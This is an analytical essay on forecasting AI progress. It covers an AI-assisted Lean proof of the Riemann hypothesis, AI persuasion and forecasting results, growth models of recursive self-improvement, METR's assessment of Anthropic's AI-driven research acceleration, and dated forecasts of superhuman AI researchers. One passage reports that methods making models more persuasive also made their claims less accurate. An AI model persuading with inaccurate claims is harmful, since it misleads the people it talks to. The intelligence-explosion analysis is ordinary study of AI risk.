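Mathematicians had picked one problem long before. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays very close to a known formula, li(x). For x above 2,657:

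> |π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

At x = 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the formula is off by less than 2 × 10¹⁰, or about one part in 100 million.

The most important result in OpenAI's October release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the weaker version, all the zeros lie to the left of a fixed vertical line whose real part is less than 1, so the error in the formula grows more slowly than x but perhaps faster than √x. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University explains that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Human experts have worked through the proof, which relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology pioneered. Dunn calls it "a surprising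 synthesis of well-known ideas".

This bears on the ceiling argument. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that problems like this one would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The October proof made connections without introducing new concepts. A model trained on everything number theorists have published has an advantage in finding such connections, even if a person could have come up with each idea it uses.

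On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Failed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, so others checked it at once. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table combines their statement with ENTER.CO's report of the public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT.

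| What could have been wrong | How the checkers tested it |
|---|---|
| The code proves some other statement | Two separate tools compared the theorem with the library's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted |
| The code has gaps or extra assumptions | Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and its main theorems use only three standard axioms |
| Lean's checking program has a bug | Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |
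| Lean's logic itself has a flaw | Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof |
| The code tampers with the check | The checkers ran on an inert export that contains only the raw proof |

According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet functions, but not for wider classes. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then checked the shortest version and found no errors. The Clay Institute hasn't recognised the solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

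The proof is therefore about as certain to be correct as anything in mathematics, but it is much less certain who should get the credit. Alpöge's own account starts from OpenAI's October release and ends about six weeks later. His method is based on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge found a simplified case in which a substitute worked, then steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for primes. There, the substitute was a long chain of transformations. Claude proposed using √X steps for primes up to X, which is 1,000 steps for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

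Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he also wrote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. All of this relies on the account of one Anthropic employee, who was writing a day after the company's shares began trading. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't say which version of Claude he used, and Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* notes that the amount of computing power was unclear. Claude's suggestion of √X is less remarkable if it came after trying thousands of other lengths.

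Claude needed less guidance on an earlier, smaller problem. In August Anthropic described a new result about the zeta function that Claude found after initial scepticism that it could make progress. Claude had other copies of itself review the proofs and look for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work, which Alpöge and a colleague then did.

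### Correct but not yet understood

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers the November proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of the ideas with the help of three AI systems, but some of its steps still lack proofs that people can readily follow. Alpöge admits that the original code is "full of garbage", and he explains in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that he was joking when he mentioned a 250,000-page written version.

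On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of the same hypothesis. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, using a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible and sees no major gaps. Masullo says it isn't ready to submit.

If Masullo's proof holds up, one very determined person could prove the hypothesis, and the advantage of working with AI was finishing in weeks instead of years. How each proof was checked matters just as much. Mathematicians have had Masullo's draft for months and are still working through its roughly 900 pages, while Lean verified a far longer argument in a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is possible because a small core of Lean checks each step against basic axioms, so no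 one has to understand the whole argument.

Outside mathematics, AI would have to convince people directly. An AI system might already produce a better analysis of a company or a war than any expert can, but experts reading it would have no quick way to tell the analysis from a confidently stated mistake.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion can be tested quickly by whether people change their minds or give money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So AI has passed experts at a skill that depends on understanding other people, as well as in formal subjects.

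Being more persuasive doesn't make a model a better reasoner, because weak arguments can persuade people. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Forecasting tournaments test something closer to judgment. People and AI systems give probabilities for the same questions before anyone knows the answers, and the organisers score them later. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

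Superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier tournaments) scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and lower scores are better. The institute's trend line projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Newer models have replaced GPT-4.5, so the comparison shows only that people still led a year ago. Even a system that overtakes them may not get far ahead, because many political and economic events are partly random, and nobody can predict a fair coin flip with better than 50% accuracy.

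Forecasts of the Riemann proof show that humans and AI can both do badly on an unusual question. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035, and Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

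The superforecasters' question was easier, since any Millennium problem counted and they had more time. Still, their Brier score on it would be 0.81, and Claude's on its own question would be 0.999, close to the worst possible. The reason Claude missed is more telling than the scores. According to Mowshowitz, it didn't consider that someone might be asking because a proof had already appeared, which a person would probably have wondered about. One question can't rank two forecasters, but a model that had helped to settle the greatest open problem in number theory, or a close relative of that model, misread an ordinary situation.

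### From some fields to reasoning in general

Chess programs have been superhuman for almost 30 years, but people did not conclude that machines would soon reason better than humans about everything, because the programs could only play chess. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are different because models of the same kind also write contracts and answer medical questions. If their strength in mathematics comes from general reasoning, they should get better at this other work as their mathematics improves.

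Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, regards the Riemann proof as a warning sign that people had named decades in advance. He thinks the methods behind it should also make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. This is a large claim, but narrower than the forecast, because it leaves out whatever people can't test. *Understanding AI* takes seriously the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

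Writing is a useful comparison because there is an enormous amount of human text to learn from but no program that can tell good prose from bad. In his newsletter the week after the proof, Mowshowitz still described AI as remarkably bad at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper tested models on golden-age detective fiction by giving them the lead-up to a scene in an obscure novel. They wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write it. The first stage of training teaches prediction, so the later stages may have made their style worse, although the instruction to write might instead prompt a showier style. By contrast, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks Google's Gemini Neon writes very well.

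The human ceiling therefore seems to hold where systems learn mainly by imitating people, but not where they can try many answers and reliably learn which one was right. Persuasion falls in between, because a donation is clear evidence that an argument worked but poor evidence that it was true. Progress in mathematics didn't slow at the level of the best humans, which is good evidence against a general limit on machine reasoning at that level. It is weaker evidence about medicine or management, where systems are still approaching the experts and nothing checks their answers as strictly as Lean checks proofs.

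A forecaster can look for more fields that could get such a checker. Software is the nearest, since Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. A company that can state exactly what a program must do could let AI search for one that provably does it. Stating the requirements is the hard part, because a client who orders accounting software often learns what it should do only after using it, whereas mathematicians have agreed since 1859 on what the Riemann hypothesis says.

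## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Developers can quickly test many ideas for improving AI by trying them on small models, which makes AI research easier to check than most knowledge work. If AI systems get good at this work, each generation could help build the next one faster, and AI could pass human reasoning sooner than it would if current trends continued. How much sooner depends on how quickly the easy ideas run out and on whether there are enough chips to test the rest.

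### A growth law for ideas

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Let R be research effort. Then A grows at the rate:

> g = c R^λ A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement gets as the easy ones run out.

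Now suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. If A doubles, and the gain applies to running models as well as training them, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Substituting A for R makes g proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises g by a factor of 2^0.1, or 7%. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers g by 7%. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 30 months when r is 1.2 and 56 months when r is 0.8, compared with 40 months at a constant rate.

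Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for growth that keeps speeding up without more outside inputs, such as staff and chips. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion wouldn't happen if r were below 1. AI could take over every research job, and the sudden increase in researchers would produce a burst of progress, but progress would then slow down.

We can't observe λ and β directly, but we can infer their ratio, r, when progress is steady. If g stays constant while R and A both grow, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency in the first stage of training tripled each year. Staff numbers and the chips used for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

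Other estimates of r fall on both sides of that boundary. Efficiency may have grown 2.5x a year in the largest training runs, which would make r about 0.8. Across the whole training process, it may have grown 10x a year, which would make r about 2.1. So whether research done entirely by AI would speed up or slow down can't be determined from the published data.

### Research also needs chips

The calculation so far treats research as if it needed only researchers. In practice most ideas have to be tested, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A standard way to include this is to split research effort into labour L and experimental compute E:

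> R = L^s × E^(1−s)

If a company spends its research budget well, s equals the share of the budget that goes to labour. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With s = 0.3, making labour 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 2.1 (12^0.3), because the researchers have no more chips to test their extra ideas on.

This also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If the number of chips is fixed and only labour grows with A, s × r has to exceed 1, so r would need to be above 3.3. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A would then lower g by 20% instead of raising it by 7%.

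The result depends heavily on s. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which s is 0.55. A 12-fold uplift would then multiply research effort by 3.9, and r would need to exceed only 1.8. Researchers have tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute, but the results are inconclusive. If each additional idea needs its own large experiment, even the estimate of a 2.1-fold gain is too high.

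Faster software research also speeds up only part of AI progress. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, efficiency supplies about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Making software research 2.1 times as fast would therefore make overall progress about 1.45 times as fast, if training compute kept growing at the same rate.

### What staff at the AI companies report

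The companies publish several numbers that bear on labour uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes the people doing a job.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x, self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | about 4x, self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | about 6x, self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model, October 2026 | about 12x, self-reported |
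| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8x |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent running its own coding agents | 100x in six months |

The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A 12-fold uplift would also mean that people's work now takes them about 8% of the time it used to. That is hard to reconcile with METR's interviews, in which Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

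METR had raised similar doubts in a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which criticised the company's survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's own survey that month asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published the 4x figure without making clear what it meant or how far the company believed it.

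Code is easier to count, but more code isn't the same as more research. Thomas Kwa of METR asked what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies about researchers' total output. Every economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer code than people. Some of his colleagues disagree.

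None of these figures measures whether AI helps decide what to research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff. Models from 2025 beat the human choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made those ratings.

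### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the total effect comes from METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, and they published their findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though the Associated Press notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

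METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

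METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that these were three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump with no lasting change in the rate. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included.

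METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed how uncertain this guess was. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic had said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance.

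METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as more information arrived.

### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, estimates of how much training has sped up, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models.

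Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the data OpenAI has published.

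McCandlish's reason is plausible, but outsiders still cannot test the 80% figure, which matters most for the forecast. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several reasonable interpretations and that its own staff disagree about it, so seeing the evidence might not settle the question.

### From 1.9x to 1.7x

The forecast depends on the AI-attributable acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps to develop them. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to imply 1.7x, far above what they had expected for November 2026. The simplest way to get this number starts from the 1.9x estimate, which is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate of 1. Taking 80% of that increase gives 0.72, and adding the old rate gives about 1.7.

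The same sum shows how much depends on METR's two uncertain inputs:

| Total acceleration | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By the formulas above, if efficiency supplies 41% of progress, software research has to go about 2.7 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7x. That requires a labour uplift of about 6 with a labour share of 0.55, and about 28 with a share of 0.3. The 12x in Anthropic's polls would fit a share of 0.4, so the 1.7x is compatible with what staff report. But anyone who thinks the 12x is greatly exaggerated has a reason to doubt the 1.7x as well.

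### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the timing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. The doubling of the public ECI's growth rate in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The growth rate for Anthropic's models did not rise until late 2025, when it rose by about the same amount.

Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because agents weren't good enough yet. So Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier.

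METR could see how much compute Anthropic put into reinforcement learning, so it could have noticed a late shift of this kind. Its remark about other causes in late 2025 suggests that it may have done so. It still attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but the breakdown of progress that would show why is redacted.

Later data should distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's rate stayed roughly constant after its jump, so if Anthropic had a similar jump, its index should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, the rate should keep increasing as the models improve.

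### OpenAI's slower rate

OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times the public frontier's rate of 14, though the two indices may not be comparable.

A 14-month average can hide a recent change, though. If OpenAI progressed at 14 points a year for the first nine months, it must have progressed at about 21 a year, or 1.5x as fast, over the last five to average 16.4. It also paused some of its training during those five months. So OpenAI's figure is good evidence against a doubling that began in 2025, but much weaker evidence against one that began in the summer of 2026.

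### Whether money explains it

Anthropic's compute spending also grew 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

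METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments, because when AI makes researchers more productive, each has more ideas worth testing. He estimates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

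As a rough calculation, suppose labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Labour then supplies 55% of the gain in research effort, measured in logarithms. If METR's 80% is the combined effect of AI and the chips bought to go with it, AI alone accounts for 55% of 80%, or 44%.

Whether to count those chips as AI's contribution depends on the question. Anthropic might not have bought them if AI hadn't made them useful, so someone asking why Anthropic sped up could reasonably credit AI with the whole speedup. Someone asking whether AI could keep accelerating on its own has to leave the chips out, since they cost money and take time to make. Tadepalli also concludes that his result favours regulations that limit research computing.

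### Easily checked tasks and a slow baseline

METR gives two more reasons its estimate could be too high. AECI shares the public index's focus on easily checked tasks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been 25% higher, the estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.5x.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations for METR's result, such as a one-time jump or developers training on what the benchmarks measure. He also looks for effects outside the labs. If AI had greatly raised programmers' productivity, he would expect their total pay (the number of programmers times their wages) to have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. This assumes that customers want much more software when it gets cheaper. If they don't, companies could get the same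 amount of code from fewer programmers.

METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the models' effect on real work. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, so the plausible range is wide. An AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.2x to 1.7x would fit most of the evidence above.

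### Testing for self-sustaining acceleration

Even if the 1.7x figure were well established, it wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic bought far more chips during the year, and self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up without such increases in chips. Cunningham and colleagues tested for this in September, before METR's report, using data from people and AI working together.

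Under their condition, if r is 1, research effort has to double every time algorithmic efficiency doubles, or growth slows down. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so research effort has to rise by about 15% for every ECI point.

Recent progress fell short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's engineers had become four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, their productivity would have risen about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only 48%. The 4x figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true gain was probably smaller.

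The result is sensitive to r. If efficiency grows 10x a year, r is 2.1, and research effort has to rise by only about 7% per point, so the 9% gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

In Anthropic's later polls, staff reported going from 6x to 12x in perhaps four months. If AECI rose at twice the public trend, or 28 points a year, it gained about nine points in that time, so the multiplier again grew 7% or 8% per point. With a labour share of 0.4, research effort rose by only about 3% per point. On these rough figures, the 12x doesn't bring Anthropic much closer to the threshold.

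### Spurts and narrow gains

Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%. Overall efficiency would therefore rise quickly for a while but could never double unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can bring at most a twofold gain.

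This model also allows for Chalmers's worry that machines could become very good at programming while their other abilities lag behind, because only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms need to feed back into research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of acceleration to show up first in software, games and mathematics. It might lead to new materials and solutions to old mathematical problems while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

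AI could speed up AI research exactly as the forecast assumes and still not improve at the judgment tasks where models lag behind experts. This is the most serious difficulty for the forecast that AI will reason better than people in general. Models might improve at those tasks indirectly if a narrow system searching for better algorithms found one that lets models learn from very few examples, which would help with any work where feedback is scarce.

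Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This economic loop can add to the acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself. However, some algorithms may work only at large scale. If so, an efficiency gain discovered by AI would be of little use until the company had enough chips, and progress would stall if training compute stopped growing.

### Naam's case against a strong loop

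Naam thinks forecasters overestimate the loop because AI can speed up AI research only by doing researchers' real tasks, and its horizons on those tasks are short. The original AI 2027 scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those he finds inside OpenAI and Google. If the horizon on real research tasks grows much more slowly than the one METR measures, full automation of AI research is much further away than the benchmarks suggest.

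Agents don't need long horizons to help, however. A researcher can hand over dozens of short tasks a day, and most of the speed-up METR found came from this kind of help. Short horizons are therefore compatible with a real speed-up today. They are a better reason to doubt that it will keep growing, because the help stops increasing once agents have taken over the short tasks and people still do the long ones.

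OpenAI's rate gives a rough idea of the size of that help. If its progress is 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, then a labour share between 0.3 and 0.55 implies that agents make its researchers two to four times as productive. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the same calculation gives 6 to 28 times. The two companies' models score about the same on public tests, so a gap that large is hard to believe. Most likely, Anthropic's figure includes some catching up and OpenAI's average hides a recent speed-up.

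## Combining the evidence into probabilities, and how past forecasts did

AI probably speeds up AI research, but nobody knows how much or for how long, and the other three questions have similarly uncertain answers. A forecaster who wants one probability for the whole forecast has to combine the four answers, and two people who agree on all four can still combine them into very different probabilities.

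### Four steps at 70%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of four steps: measured gains continue, they hold in real work, they extend to judgment and take AI past the best humans, and automating AI research speeds up the remaining progress. If the steps are independent, like separate coin tosses, the chance that all four happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. If one underlying fact decides all four, either all happen or none do, and the chance is 70%.

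A simple example lies between the two. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current training methods produce broad abilities. If they do, each step has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each step has a 40% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now 0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴, or about 40%.

That is probably closer to the truth than either extreme. More computing power and better reinforcement learning raise both benchmark scores and success rates on OpenAI's internal tasks, and automated research depends on AI doing well at real work inside the companies. Judgment is the step least tied to the others, because feedback can stay scarce while everything else improves.

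A forecaster can avoid guessing at the correlation by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. For example, if the probabilities are 70% for continued gains, 85% for real work given continued gains, and 65% for judgment given both, the probability of all three is 39%. This calculation leaves out the speed-up of AI research because the trend can continue without it, and the speed-up mainly changes the date.

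People also combine probabilities correctly but then bet on the wrong event. Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance to a scenario in which AI does half of those jobs less than ten years later. A reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten concluded that Alexander should bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But multiplying the two numbers gives a 12.5% chance of something that could happen as late as 2037.

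### Why one date isn't enough

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known forecast in this debate, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

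In such forecasts, the most likely year usually comes before the median. The event can't happen before today but could happen decades from now, so the probability rises early and falls off slowly. A single date leaves out this long tail. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human engineers. They assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can.

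| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 5, 15 and 44 months |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 5 months, 29 months and 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 10 months, 41 months and 44 years |

Kokotajlo and Halstead had the same 10% date, so they had equal reason to prepare for a very fast 2027. Their medians were 14 months apart, but their 90% dates were almost 20 years apart. Someone who compared only the medians would miss both the agreement about 2027 and the size of the disagreement about later decades.

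### The AI Futures Project's November update

Three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November the whole group forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

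Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress in choosing experiments, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Anthropic staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
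| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each new point on the capability index helps researchers | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips, if such a loop takes off | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if staff reports are accurate. If instead AI did no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since, it gives July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, so SAR has to come before then.

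The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for unknowns such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. The filtered model keeps only the futures in which AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, a figure based on an interpretation of METR's report. The median date for SAR in those futures is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moves the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 times in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures selected on the November figure alone.

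The six dates fall within about 18 months of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use Anthropic's figures, METR's reading of them, or both. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate, or if the company was partly catching up with OpenAI, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The filtered model can also be checked against the present, because in its median case AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of Anthropic's staff 64% of the time is consistent with that. But OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the model OpenAI released that month.

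Reaching TED-AI takes a further step after SAR. Suppose one of the authors gives 60% to SAR in 2027 and 50% to TED-AI before 2028. If AI can do AI research in 2027, he then expects a five-in-six chance that it will also beat top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo argues that the gap would be short because weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data to learn would disappear quickly once progress accelerates. If AI has to practise in hospitals, courts and markets before it masters their work, the gap would be years.

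### What the missed speed-up says about the model

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The authors had also called it a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness that three ways of setting the model, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, predicted similar dates. But the three methods fed the same model and the same people chose their inputs, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error common to all three.

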